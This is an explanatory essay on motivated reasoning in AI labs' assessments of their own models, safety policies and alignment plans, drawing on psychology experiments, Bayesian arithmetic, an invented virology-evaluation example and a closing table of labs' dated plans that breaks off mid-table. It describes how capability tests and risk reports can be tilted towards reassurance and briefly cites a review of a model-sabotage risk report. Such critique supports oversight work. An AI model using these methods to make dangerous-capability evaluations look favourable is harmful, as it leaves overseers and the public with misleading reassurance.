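# Motivated reasoning in AI labs' assessments of their own safety, strategy and research plans

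## What is motivated reasoning, and where can it enter an AI lab's account of itself?

Motivated reasoning occurs when wanting a particular conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or accepts evidence. Psychologists have mostly studied it in people judging their own health, abilities and opinions, but it can affect anyone with a stake in an answer, including people at the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, three of the leading AI labs, test their own models for dangerous abilities, decide what the results mean, and publish their reasons for building such models. Researchers also judge their own work when they argue that their research will make AI safer. All of these are self-assessments, meaning judgements that people write about a system, plan or organisation for which they are responsible.

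A self-assessment can be accurate, and its authors often know the system better than anyone else. But they usually prefer one answer to another, so a reader has to decide how much that preference affected the result.

### Wanting an answer and wanting the right answer

In a widely used account based on several decades of experiments, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) separated two goals that people bring to a question. People with an accuracy goal want the correct answer, whatever it is, and use the methods that seem most appropriate. A directional goal is the wish to reach a particular answer, and it leads people to use the methods that seem most likely to produce it. One person can have both goals at once. In one experiment she describes, people watched a taped discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention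 to their prospective date and remembered more about that person, which fits an accuracy goal. They also liked that person better than the other two, which fits a directional goal.

In Kunda's theory, people with a directional goal still cannot believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. To build the case, they search their memory for facts and rules that favour the conclusion, and sometimes combine these into new theories. They do not notice that they have retrieved only part of what they know, or that with a different goal they might have justified the opposite conclusion. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase borrowed from earlier researchers.

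Kunda tested the idea with an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the risks as serious. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably held much the same beliefs about caffeine beforehand. In a later study, Kunda and a colleague asked people to grade the methods of a medical study. Readers whose own caffeine habits made the findings threatening graded the methods lower, but they could still tell the strong parts from the weak ones and acknowledged that some parts were strong.

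A long and careful assessment can therefore still be biased. Kunda points out that people can process evidence in depth while leaning towards an answer. The legal scholar Dan Kahan notes in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that researchers have found motivated reasoning among expert scientists too.

### One test result, several explanations

An invented example helps to distinguish motivated reasoning from related concepts. Suppose a lab has promised to hold back any model that solves at least half of a set of 40 hard virology problems until new safeguards are ready, which would take three months. A new model solves 22 of them, or 55%. The head of testing, who wants to release on time, checks the 22 successes and drops six problems whose answers may have leaked into the training data. That leaves 16 out of 34, or 47%, and the lab announces that the model is below the threshold. Nobody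 checks the 18 failures, in four of which the model's software tools had crashed. Dropping those four as well would give 16 out of 30, or 53%.

If the head of testing sincerely believes the 47% figure but stopped checking there because of the release date, that is motivated reasoning. Dropping a leaked problem is good practice, and each of the six decisions could be defended, so the bias came from stopping the checks at that figure.

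Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. It could produce the same spreadsheet. The head of testing may not have cared about the date, and 55% may have looked like a mistake because earlier models had done badly at virology. Psychologists argued for years about whether they could distinguish confirmation bias from motivated reasoning. In a 1979 experiment that Kunda discusses, supporters and opponents of the death penalty each criticised the methods of whichever study went against them. They may have wanted to keep their views, or the opposing study may have seemed less plausible given what they already believed. The caffeine experiment compared women with men to try to rule out prior belief as the explanation.

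Lying differs from motivated reasoning because the liar knows the claim is false. The head of testing would be lying if they said the six answers had leaked while knowing they had not. Strategic misrepresentation is similar to lying and means knowingly giving a false estimate to win approval, such as telling the board that the safeguards will take three weeks while expecting three months. In motivated reasoning, people mislead themselves first. The forum essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?* gives the example of someone playing a computer game alone at 10 pm who knows it is time for bed but decides that this turn isn't a very natural stopping point.

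Open advocacy need not mislead anyone. If the head of sales circulates a memo titled "The case for releasing in June", colleagues know it argues for one side and can ask for the other. An honest error, such as a script miscounting the successes, could as easily have gone the other way, and the team corrects it when someone points it out. A convenient conclusion can also be correct, which critics of the labs can easily forget. If someone had gone through all 18 failures and found nothing wrong with them, 47% would be the right figure and the lab's conclusion would be correct.

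### An argument written after its conclusion

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Bottom Line*, used a parable to address how much a reader should learn from an argument whose author had already chosen the conclusion. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp on the lid are evidence about which box it is. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever box's owner pays more. Box B's owner pays more, so the arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and none that favour A. A curious inquirer instead lists all the signs for both boxes, works out what they imply, and only then writes down an 85% probability that box B contains the diamond.

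The two sheets look similar, but their last lines have different causes. If the signs had been different, the inquirer would have written a different number, but the arguer would have written the same sentence, because it depended only on the bids. For Yudkowsky, the arguer's conclusion is therefore evidence only of who paid more, whatever arguments the arguer writes above it. In the invented lab, if management had settled on the release date and would have accepted no other result, then "below the line" is evidence about the release date and very little evidence about virology.

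*Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) argues that a convincing argument from a clever arguer is still weak evidence for its claim, because convincing arguments are hard to make, and usually harder for a false claim than for a true one. This fits with Kunda's finding that people must be able to justify what they want to believe, so some conclusions are too far from the evidence for even a motivated author to reach. How strong the evidence is depends on how much less likely the author would have been to produce an equally good argument if the claim were false, which a likelihood ratio expresses as a number.

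The other reply, *Against the Bottom Line*, starts from the observation that people usually reach conclusions by intuition and find reasons afterwards. On this view, reasoning goes wrong during checking, when people stop too early because they like the answer, or keep looking for better arguments only for their favourite. This seems to describe the head of testing better than the parable does. It also means that a lab does nothing wrong by starting with a hunch that its model is safe, provided that the checking could have changed its mind.

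### What the labs write, and what depends on it

Much of the labs' writing about risk centres on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that a lab has said will trigger stronger safeguards or further analysis. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers with published safety policies and names such thresholds as a common component. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use biological or chemical weapons. Another concerns models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress. OpenAI uses a "High" rating for a similar purpose. It treated its GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical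 risk, but not in AI self-improvement.

The lab itself decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and sometimes a great deal depends on the decision. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or stronger safeguards were in place. The first version went further, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research institute GovAI. In it, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

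Vague thresholds leave more room for motivated reasoning. Kunda describes a study in which people were more likely to rate themselves above average on ambiguous traits than on clearly defined ones, and less likely to do so when given a specific definition. Some of the labs' thresholds are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its log of changes to the policy that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

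Four kinds of document carry these judgements to other people.

In a **safety case**, a developer argues step by step, with evidence for each claim, that the risks of using a system for a particular purpose are acceptably low. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to catastrophic risk from AI. The developer writes the case to show that the chance of catastrophe is below an agreed level, for example 0.1%, and an evaluator, such as a regulator or industry committee, assesses it. Whether the system goes into use depends on that assessment. According to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, an internal governance body at Google DeepMind must approve a safety case before broad deployment, so the evaluator works for the developer.

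A **risk report** is a lab's periodic published assessment of the catastrophic risk its models pose. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report, which must be approved by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and the public receives a redacted version. Anthropic requires an outside review only in some cases, such as when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk. The company must explain in the report whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, so its decision to continue developing and deploying them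 rests partly on this document.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, sees an important difference between these two kinds of document. A safety case is meant to show that the developer has met a standard, whereas a risk report should describe the level of risk "whatever it is" (Karnofsky 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). In the terms of the parable, whoever writes a safety case starts with the bottom line already written. That is acceptable as open advocacy, so long as readers treat it as one side's argument and someone argues the other. A risk report is supposed to be the curious inquirer's work, so readers have more reason to feel misled if it turns out to be the arguer's.

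In strategy statements, a lab explains why it builds powerful AI and under what conditions it would stop. Senior leaders write or approve these statements for employees, possible recruits, investors, officials and the public. In the introduction to its current policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the more careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. This argument implies that the company should keep building, and if it is wrong, the company may have no good reason to exist in its present form. Other people also rely on these statements when making plans. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, one critic wrote that people had made career decisions based on the earlier promise to pause. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in this but had seen few specifics.

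Finally, a research agenda sets out which problems a group plans to work on and why solving them would help. The researchers who want to do the work usually write it, and managers, funders and job-seekers use it to decide where to commit budgets and years of their careers. In the same comment thread, one participant estimated that around 60% of the field's talent and funding had moved towards plans that combined testing models with conditional commitments from labs. Another thought such claims overstated the shift. Even if the share were much smaller, the people who proposed those plans would have a good deal to lose if the plans turned out badly.

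### The interests involved

A lab's obvious interest is revenue, since a model it holds back earns nothing. Release dates add pressure, because a delay lets competitors go first. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Careers matter too, but they do not always favour a reassuring answer, since safety staff may gain from a finding that risk is high and their work is urgent.

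Bias that comes from belief in a mission is harder to spot. Someone who thinks the world is safer with their lab at the frontier will see a long delay as a danger to everyone, and can want the convenient result for unselfish reasons. Because that person has nothing to feel guilty about, they may be less likely to notice the bias.

Karnofsky gives a rare first-hand description of how this felt. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, because it would have required a pause or slowdown, and Karnofsky saw little public benefit in that. This created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. Karnofsky does not think that Anthropic actually made unreasonable calls. The testimony about pressure deserves a lot of weight, although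 it also served Karnofsky's argument for dropping the old commitments. The denial that it led to unreasonable calls deserves less weight because, if Kunda is right, people whose judgement had been distorted by that pressure would sincerely report that it hadn't.

### What an outsider can observe

None of this shows that any particular assessment is biased. An outsider can see that a lab had an interest in a conclusion, but not whether that interest produced it. Kunda explains that experimenters test this by giving the same evidence to people with opposite goals, or opposite evidence to people with the same goal. A published risk report doesn't allow such a comparison because it gives one lab's result for one model.

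Suspecting a lab of motivated reasoning does not by itself show whether its conclusions are wrong. Yudkowsky warned against using the parable to dismiss unwelcome conclusions, because even if a very clever arguer mentions the sunshine, "it is still probably daytime". Critics have motives too, and can stop checking a lab's claims as soon as they have found its motives.

Outsiders can sometimes examine how the lab produced its assessment, including who drafted it, whether the lab fixed its criteria before seeing the results, and when reviewers became involved. The timing of review may matter a good deal. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to have to justify their judgements showed less bias, but only if they learned this before they saw the evidence. If the same holds in a lab, a review that staff know is coming should reduce bias more than one that management arranges after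 the draft is finished.

Readers can also examine a lab's choice of tests. Clymer and colleagues point out that it is easy for developers to show that a model has a dangerous ability, since one set of successes is enough, but much harder to show that it lacks one. The model may fail only because the testers prompted it badly. A weak test therefore tends to favour the lab, so it is reasonable to ask whether the test could have detected the ability if the model had it.

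Motivated reasoning can also enter a lab's response to unwelcome results. In October 2024, a year into its first policy, Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that the risk of a serious underestimate was low and said it was now tracking such gaps. It had also finished one round of testing three days after a three-month deadline, and it responded by extending the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes testing worse. An unbiased lab could have responded in these ways, but so could a lab relaxing a rule it found inconvenient. The difference would show up in the next rounds of tests, where a reader can check whether the missing techniques were included and whether the scores went up.

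## How can an assessment turn a conclusion reached in advance into a finding?

People who assess an AI model make many decisions, and they can often guess which result each option will favour. In the invented virology example, the head of testing brought the model's score below 50% by checking only its successes. The same person could have reached "below the threshold" through several other choices, some made before the test began and some after it ended, and most of these would not have required a false statement.

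### Before the test

The lab first has to choose a scope. It can test the model alone or with the software tools that customers will connect to it, and it can measure how much the model helps beginners or trained scientists. Each of these options is sensible, but a lab that expects an unwelcome result for trained scientists can test only beginners, get a truthful "low risk" result, and leave "for beginners" out of the summary.

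Someone also has to define the threshold. A threshold of solving half of 40 problems is precise, but the lab may have picked it because it expected the model to solve about 40% of them. If the threshold is "significant help", the lab can decide what counts as significant after seeing what the model does.

The design of a test or survey gives assessors more ways to favor a conclusion they have already reached. Testers can keep a score down by allowing only one attempt per problem. Survey designers can influence the answers through their wording and choice of respondents, which is why METR (2026) objected to the sample size and framing of a survey of Anthropic staff. A design can also skew a result unintentionally. In a follow-up to its own trial of how much AI speeds up software developers, METR warned that the raw data probably understated the speed-up, because some developers declined to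 take part or kept some of their work out of the study. Because METR gave the likely direction of the error, readers can allow for it.

People also tend to look for evidence on the side they have already chosen. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* (2022), participants made a perceptual judgement and could then gather more information before giving a final answer. They gathered more about the option they had already picked, especially if they were confident, and so they often kept a wrong answer. The effect disappeared when the experimenters controlled what participants saw. This confirmation bias is a reason not to let a team that has already formed a view of a model choose all of the model's tests.

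### Knowing one's side before reading the evidence

All of these decisions are riskier when the people making them know in advance which answer they want. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) describes an experiment that separated the effect of knowing one's side while reading the evidence from the effect of having a side at all. Pairs of students received 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. They had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and both paid legal fees for every five minutes that they failed to agree. If they never agreed, the driver had to pay $30,560, the amount a real judge had awarded after reading the same material. The students did not know this figure.

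Before bargaining, each student wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement and guessed what the judge had awarded. Students earned a one-dollar bonus if their guess was within $5,000 of the real award, according to the economist David Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). They therefore had a small reason to be accurate and no reason to exaggerate.

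Some pairs learned their roles before they read the testimony. Others read it and wrote down their guesses first, then learned their roles just before bargaining. Of the pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. Motorcyclists and drivers disagreed systematically about what was fair and what the judge would do only if they knew their roles from the start. Everyone had a side by the time the bargaining began, so ordinary hard bargaining can't explain the difference. The hypothesis, as Autor puts it, is that it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it.

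The size of the effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory for *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Early knowledge of roles again reduced settlements, but by much less. They found that how participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for all of this smaller drop. Their Bayesian analysis found that no effect was more likely than an effect, although they still considered the replication a success. It seems safest to treat the original result as showing how the bias can work, without relying on the gap between 28% and 6%.

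Staff at an AI lab are always in the position of the first group, because they know who employs them before they see any results. Warning them about the bias may not help much. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, report that negotiators they had told about the bias in earlier work expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think themselves immune. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked better. Among 49 pairs of business students, 35% of the pairs without this instruction failed to settle, compared with 4% of the pairs who received it. Without the instruction, students in the motorcyclist's role guessed that the judge would award about $22,000 more, on average, than students in the driver's role did. With it, the gap fell to less than $5,000. All the students had read about the weaknesses, but apparently they gave them little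 weight unless asked to list them.

### While the results come in

Once there are results, the assessors have to decide which ones to doubt. The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) studied this kind of decision with a fake medical test. People tested their own saliva with a strip that was really plain paper and never changed colour. The experimenters told some of them that an unchanged strip meant a health problem, and told the others that it meant they were fine.

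Everyone therefore saw the strip behave the same way. The people for whom this was bad news took longer to accept that the test had finished and were more likely to test themselves again. They also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more recent events that might have distorted the result. The people for whom it was good news mostly accepted the result.

A sceptic could answer that most people expect to be healthy, so bad news is more surprising and deserves a second look. Motivated reasoning is often hard to tell from confirmation bias in this way, and Edwards and Smith (1996) say it is widely accepted that people's prior beliefs affect how closely they scrutinise an argument. But if a lab rechecks only its alarming results, its assessment leans towards reassurance whether the cause is motivated reasoning or confirmation bias, and the reader has to allow for that.

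Assessors also have to decide when to stop gathering evidence. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, studied this decision in a way that avoids the sceptic's objection. In their experiment, 84 people watched televisions and telephones pass along an on-screen conveyor belt and judged whether they were visiting a television factory or a telephone factory. Each factory mostly made its own product but sometimes made the other. Participants earned points for a correct judgement and could watch for as long as they liked. They had also "invested" in one of the factories, so they gained points when they were in it and lost points when they were in the other. These gains and losses didn't depend on their answers, so participants had nothing to gain by answering wishfully.

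Even so, participants stopped watching sooner, and on more mixed evidence, when they concluded that they were in the factory they had invested in. They mistook 31% of the bad factories for good ones and 25% of the good ones for bad ones. A second study with 92 people found the same pattern.

To work out why, the researchers fitted a model in which each item on the belt pushes a running total towards one of two boundaries, and the person answers when the total reaches a boundary. Participants behaved as if the total had started slightly closer to the answer they wanted. It also moved towards the right answer faster when that answer was the welcome one. A biased starting point alone would matter less as evidence came in. But if people also give welcome evidence more weight, extra testing may not correct the bias and could even increase it. The differences were modest, and this on-screen factory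 game is very different from a safety evaluation, so the study is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the bias at an AI lab.

### When writing up

Assessments often list a lot of evidence and then say that "taken together" it indicates low risk. The list might include two benchmarks, some staff opinions, a trial with volunteers and an absence of incidents. If the authors don't say which items the conclusion depends on, nobody can overturn it, because whenever a critic discredits one item, the authors can say that the others are enough. Long lists also look stronger than they are when the items share a flaw. If the testers prompted the model badly, for example, both benchmark scores will be too low.

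Authors may also acknowledge that testers could have missed an ability but call this unlikely, without giving a probability or an experiment to support that judgment. The conclusion may still be right. In a March 2026 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experimentation. But small doubts add up. If an argument needs five steps to hold, and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%.

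Finally, a lab can change the threshold after seeing the score. Suppose the virology model had scored 70%, and the lab then announced that written problems are a poor measure of laboratory skill and that only a practical trial would count. The lab may well be right, since people often set thresholds before they know what a capable model looks like. But if it would have accepted a score of 30% as proof of safety without questioning the test, it should treat 70% as evidence of danger.

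### What a favourable verdict is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how little a reader may learn from an assessment shaped by these practices. Suppose that, before anyone reads the assessment, a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Among 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. The assessors rate 95% of the safe models (760) and 70% of the dangerous ones (140) as "low risk". Of the 900 models rated "low risk", 140 are therefore dangerous, so a reader who sees that rating should put the chance of danger at about 16%, only slightly below the original 20%.

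If stricter assessors clear the same 95% of safe models but only 10% of dangerous ones, they give 780 favourable verdicts, of which 20 are wrong. The same "low risk" verdict now lowers the chance that a model is dangerous to about 3%.

A likelihood ratio expresses the difference in one number. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that the model is safe and the evidence is the favourable verdict. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4, for the lenient assessors and 0.95 ÷ 0.10, or 9.5, for the strict ones. The reader multiplies the odds of safety by this ratio. The odds start at 4 to 1, since 80% is four times 20%, and rise to about 5.4 to 1 after the lenient verdict or 38 to 1 after the strict one. If the assessors would clear every model whatever they found, like Yudkowsky's clever arguer who had already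 been paid to write the last line, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

Both groups treat safe models the same way but would report differently on a dangerous one, so a reader who sees only one favourable report about one model can't tell which group wrote it. A lab could estimate how often its assessors would report favourably on a dangerous model by training some models to have the dangerous ability, mixing them with others that lack it, and asking assessors who don't know which is which to run their usual procedure. Without such a check, the reader has to guess that rate from how the lab did the assessment.

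When a lab leans towards reassurance, its unwelcome verdicts deserve more attention than its reassuring ones, which give readers little information. In the first example, the assessors would give a "high risk" verdict to 60 dangerous models and 40 safe ones, so that verdict would raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 60%.

### Rerunning only the failures

Rerunning a test when a model fails can turn a fairly good test into a poor one. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a test. If the lab reruns the test up to two times after a failure and accepts any pass, it blocks a dangerous model only if the model fails three times in a row. If the runs are independent, the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the lab clears about 49% of dangerous models. If people outside the lab hear only that the model passed, they will go on assuming that the figure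 is 20%.

If the chance of danger again starts at 20% and safe models pass the test 95% of the time, a pass on a single run should lower that chance to 5%, but a pass under the rerun rule should lower it only to about 11%. This calculation assumes that runs are independent, which real runs seldom fully are. A model that fails because it plainly has the ability being tested will probably fail again, so reruns will do less harm than the calculation suggests. They do the most harm when results vary by luck from one run to the next.

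Rechecking odd results is good practice. Software crashes, graders make mistakes, and a result that contradicts a lot of solid evidence is more likely than others to be an error, so a lab that never rechecked anything would publish more mistakes. The bias comes from rechecking only the results on one side. If the lab in the example ran every test three times and went with the majority, it would clear only about 10% of dangerous models, again assuming independent runs. That is half the error rate of a single run, while the one-sided rule more than doubled it, and both rules need at most three runs per model.

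The same thing happens when staff correct real mistakes on one side only, as the head of testing did. Suppose a model can solve 50 out of 100 problems. If crashes make it fail five of those and leaked answers let it pass five it can't solve, the errors cancel and it scores 50. Removing only the leaked successes lowers the score to 45, which is less accurate than the uncorrected score.

Checking every result closely takes a lot of work, so a lab can instead check a random sample of the welcome results as carefully as it checks the unwelcome ones, or decide before the test what will trigger a rerun and how many runs will count. Some scientific journals apply a similar idea in registered reports, where reviewers approve a study's methods before its results exist.

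### Questions to put to an assessment

A reader can ask most of the following questions without inside knowledge, and a missing answer is itself some evidence. Hagenbach and Saucet, two economists who study how people read incomplete disclosures, note that it is often natural to interpret a lack of precise evidence as unfavourable to whoever is reporting. Labs sometimes have good reasons to withhold details, such as keeping weapon instructions out of circulation, but those reasons rarely apply to how many times they ran a test.

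- Does the conclusion cover more users, tools or kinds of harm than the tests did?
- Did the lab fix the threshold before it saw any results, and if it changed the threshold later, would it have done so after the opposite score?
- How often would this test miss the ability in a model that has it, and has anyone tried it on such a model?
- Who chose the tests and the people surveyed, and did they already have a view of the answer?
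- How many runs were there, and did the lab check the welcome results as hard as the unwelcome ones?
- Why did testing stop when it did?
- Which single piece of evidence would have changed the conclusion if it had come out the other way?
- How likely do the authors think each remaining doubt is, and what did they do to find out?

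## How well do organisations judge their own plans?

A plan with a date is easier to check than a claim that a model is safe, because once the date passes, the work is either finished or not. Researchers have compared plans with outcomes for student theses, power-station repairs and railways, and have repeatedly found that people take longer and spend more than they expected. AI labs also publish dated plans, including plans for making their models safe.

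### The inside view and the outside view

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) named this pattern the planning fallacy and traced it to the kind of information people use. Planners who take the inside view estimate how each part of the project will go, while those who take the outside view ask how long similar projects usually took. The inside view tends to produce dates that are too early, because a project finishes on time only if nothing goes wrong, and people underrate how small chances of a mishap add up. The outside view doesn't require planners to predict which mishap will occur.

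People can know how similar projects turned out and still not use this "outside view" when they forecast their own. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum on decision-making. After a year's work, each member wrote down how much longer the project would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert replied that about 40% had given up and none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The expert had known this and had still estimated 30 months or less. The team dropped the subject, carried on, and finished about eight years later.

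*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports several studies that measured the error among university students. The average times below cover only work the students eventually finished, so they leave out some of the worst cases.

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Schoolwork planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% |
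| Personal tasks planned for the coming week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% |
| School project, predicted while thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% |
| Computer assignment, no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% |
| Computer assignment, after recalling past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38.1% |
| Computer assignment, after linking past work to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60.0% |

The thesis students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could, and fewer than half had finished by then. Students seem to have believed their forecasts. In the study of weekly tasks, those who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the others. On average, students were 74% certain that they would finish their schoolwork by the dates they predicted, but only about half that percentage did. When students thought aloud, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would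 do the work and only 7% were about past projects. The forecasts were still informative, since students who predicted later dates for their theses tended to finish later.

As the last two rows show, reminding students of their record hardly helped. The bias disappeared only when they also had to work out when they would finish if this assignment went like earlier ones, and describe how that could happen. Their errors were still no smaller on average, but they were now as likely to guess too late as too early. Students who forecast someone else's completion date made more use of that person's record but guessed too late, so outsiders' forecasts can be biased too.

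### Optimism, misrepresentation or selection

The students had little to gain from giving a false date, but people who propose railways and bridges often need a low estimate to win approval. In 2002 the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg, with Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Average overruns were about 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Costs exceeded the estimate in almost nine out of ten projects, and estimates had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg argues that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes, so he attributes much of the error to strategic misrepresentation.

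But sincere optimism can also survive a bad record. When Buehler and colleagues asked students why they had missed earlier target dates, the students gave more temporary and more specific reasons than they gave for a friend's lateness. Someone who blames every delay on a one-off event will see little to learn from any of them. Kahneman and Tversky also note that people often underestimate time and cost even when they face a penalty for doing so.

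Choosing the plan with the most favourable estimate can lead to overruns even when nobody is lying or biased. Suppose three firms honestly estimate the cost of a city's new tunnel at £90 million, £100 million and £110 million, and the true cost is £100 million. The estimates are right on average, but the city picks the lowest and the tunnel goes 11% over budget. A lab's leaders could make the same mistake by funding whichever research proposal has the earliest projected result.

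These explanations make different predictions. If promoters misrepresent costs, their private estimates should be higher than their public ones, whereas sincere optimists would be just as wrong in private. Promoters who misrepresent costs should also become more accurate once approval no longer depends on the figure. If selection is the cause, overruns should grow with the number of rival proposals. Selection can't explain the late theses, because nobody chose those students for predicting early completion dates. All of these causes could still affect the same railway project.

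Sincere optimism doesn't always involve motivated reasoning. Buehler and colleagues suspect that people most readily dismiss their past record when they dislike what it implies, which would be motivated reasoning. But people can also neglect the record because they are focused on the plan. A missed deadline alone is therefore weak evidence that the planner's wishes distorted the forecast, and even weaker evidence that the planner lied.

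Wishes affect judgement more clearly once a plan is under way. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students played an executive dividing $20 million of research money between a company's two divisions. An earlier round of funding had gone to just one division, chosen either by the student or by a predecessor. When that division had done badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it about $13 million, while those who had inherited the choice gave it a little over $9 million. Both groups had the same figures, so the extra money seems to have come from a wish to justify the first decision, a pattern psychologists call escalation of commitment. The money was imaginary, but the result is a good reason not to let the person who launched a plan be the only judge of whether to continue it.

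### Forecasting from a reference class

Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. Kahneman and Tversky set out five steps, which the invented lab from the earlier sections could apply to its estimate that new safeguards will take three months.

1. **Choose a class of similar projects.** The lab finds ten past security and safeguard projects, some of them at other companies.
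2. **Find out how they went.** They took 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.4 times as long as planned. The average is 1.5, which would turn three months into 4.5.
3. **Estimate from the details of this case.** The team still says three months.
4. **Judge how well such estimates predict results.** Given two past plans, the team can tell which one ran later 75% of the time. Doubling that proportion and subtracting 1 gives a score of 0.5, where 0 is pure guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.
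5. **Move the estimate towards the class average.** The corrected figure is 4.5 + 0.5 × (3 − 4.5), or 3.75 months.

*Planning for the planning fallacy* explains that Flyvbjerg and colleagues simplified the method by comparing predicted with actual costs in a large sample of projects. A planner can then add a margin based on the acceptable risk of overrun. Eight of the ten projects above finished within 1.8 times the planned period, so a lab that wants an 80% chance of meeting its date should allow 5.4 months.

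The evidence on accuracy is encouraging but limited. Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. Flyvbjerg (2006) reports in *From Nobel Prize to project management* that the American Planning Association endorsed reference class forecasting in 2005 for use alongside traditional methods, but this endorsement doesn't show that the method is accurate. In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke tested it on data from real projects and found that it forecast both cost and time better than the usual methods.

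Reference class forecasting can still be badly wrong. Planners used it for the Edinburgh tram, according to *The outside view*. The promoters expected one planned line to cost £320 million, and the forecast gave an 80% chance that it would cost no more than £400 million. The city eventually opened a line on a partly different route for £776 million.

### A reference class for an alignment plan

Choosing a class of comparable projects is harder for a plan to align AI, that is, to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Kahneman and Tversky accept that some forecasts are "essentially unique", such as when someone will find an effective cure for leukaemia. Aligning systems much smarter than humans looks like a similar problem. But Kahneman and Tversky also warn that knowing a project closely or being intensely involved in it makes it seem more unusual than it is, and both are true of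 a lab's own researchers.

They propose changing the quantity being forecast. Development projects in different technologies may not have comparable absolute costs, but a planner can still compare their percentage overruns. An alignment plan could similarly be split into parts, each compared with its own class of past cases. Other companies' multi-year pledges are a fair class for judging whether the promised resources will arrive, and the lab's record on dated engineering goals is a fair class for its tools and security work. For the core scientific work, the nearest class is probably past attempts to solve an open problem by a fixed date, which vary too much to support a precise figure. A planner could pick whichever class gives the most flattering forecast, so it helps to choose the class before looking up the outcomes.

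### How the labs' dated plans stand

| Plan | Target | Judge and test | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of compute secured by July 2023 for superintelligence alignment | July 2027 | No clear way of counting | Far below 20% when the team closed, by Kahn's sources |
| OpenAI: solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment | July 2027 | Must convince the machine learning and safety community | Unsolved; team dissolved in May 2024 |
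| OpenAI: automated research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI, by its own measurements | Declared met on 6 September |
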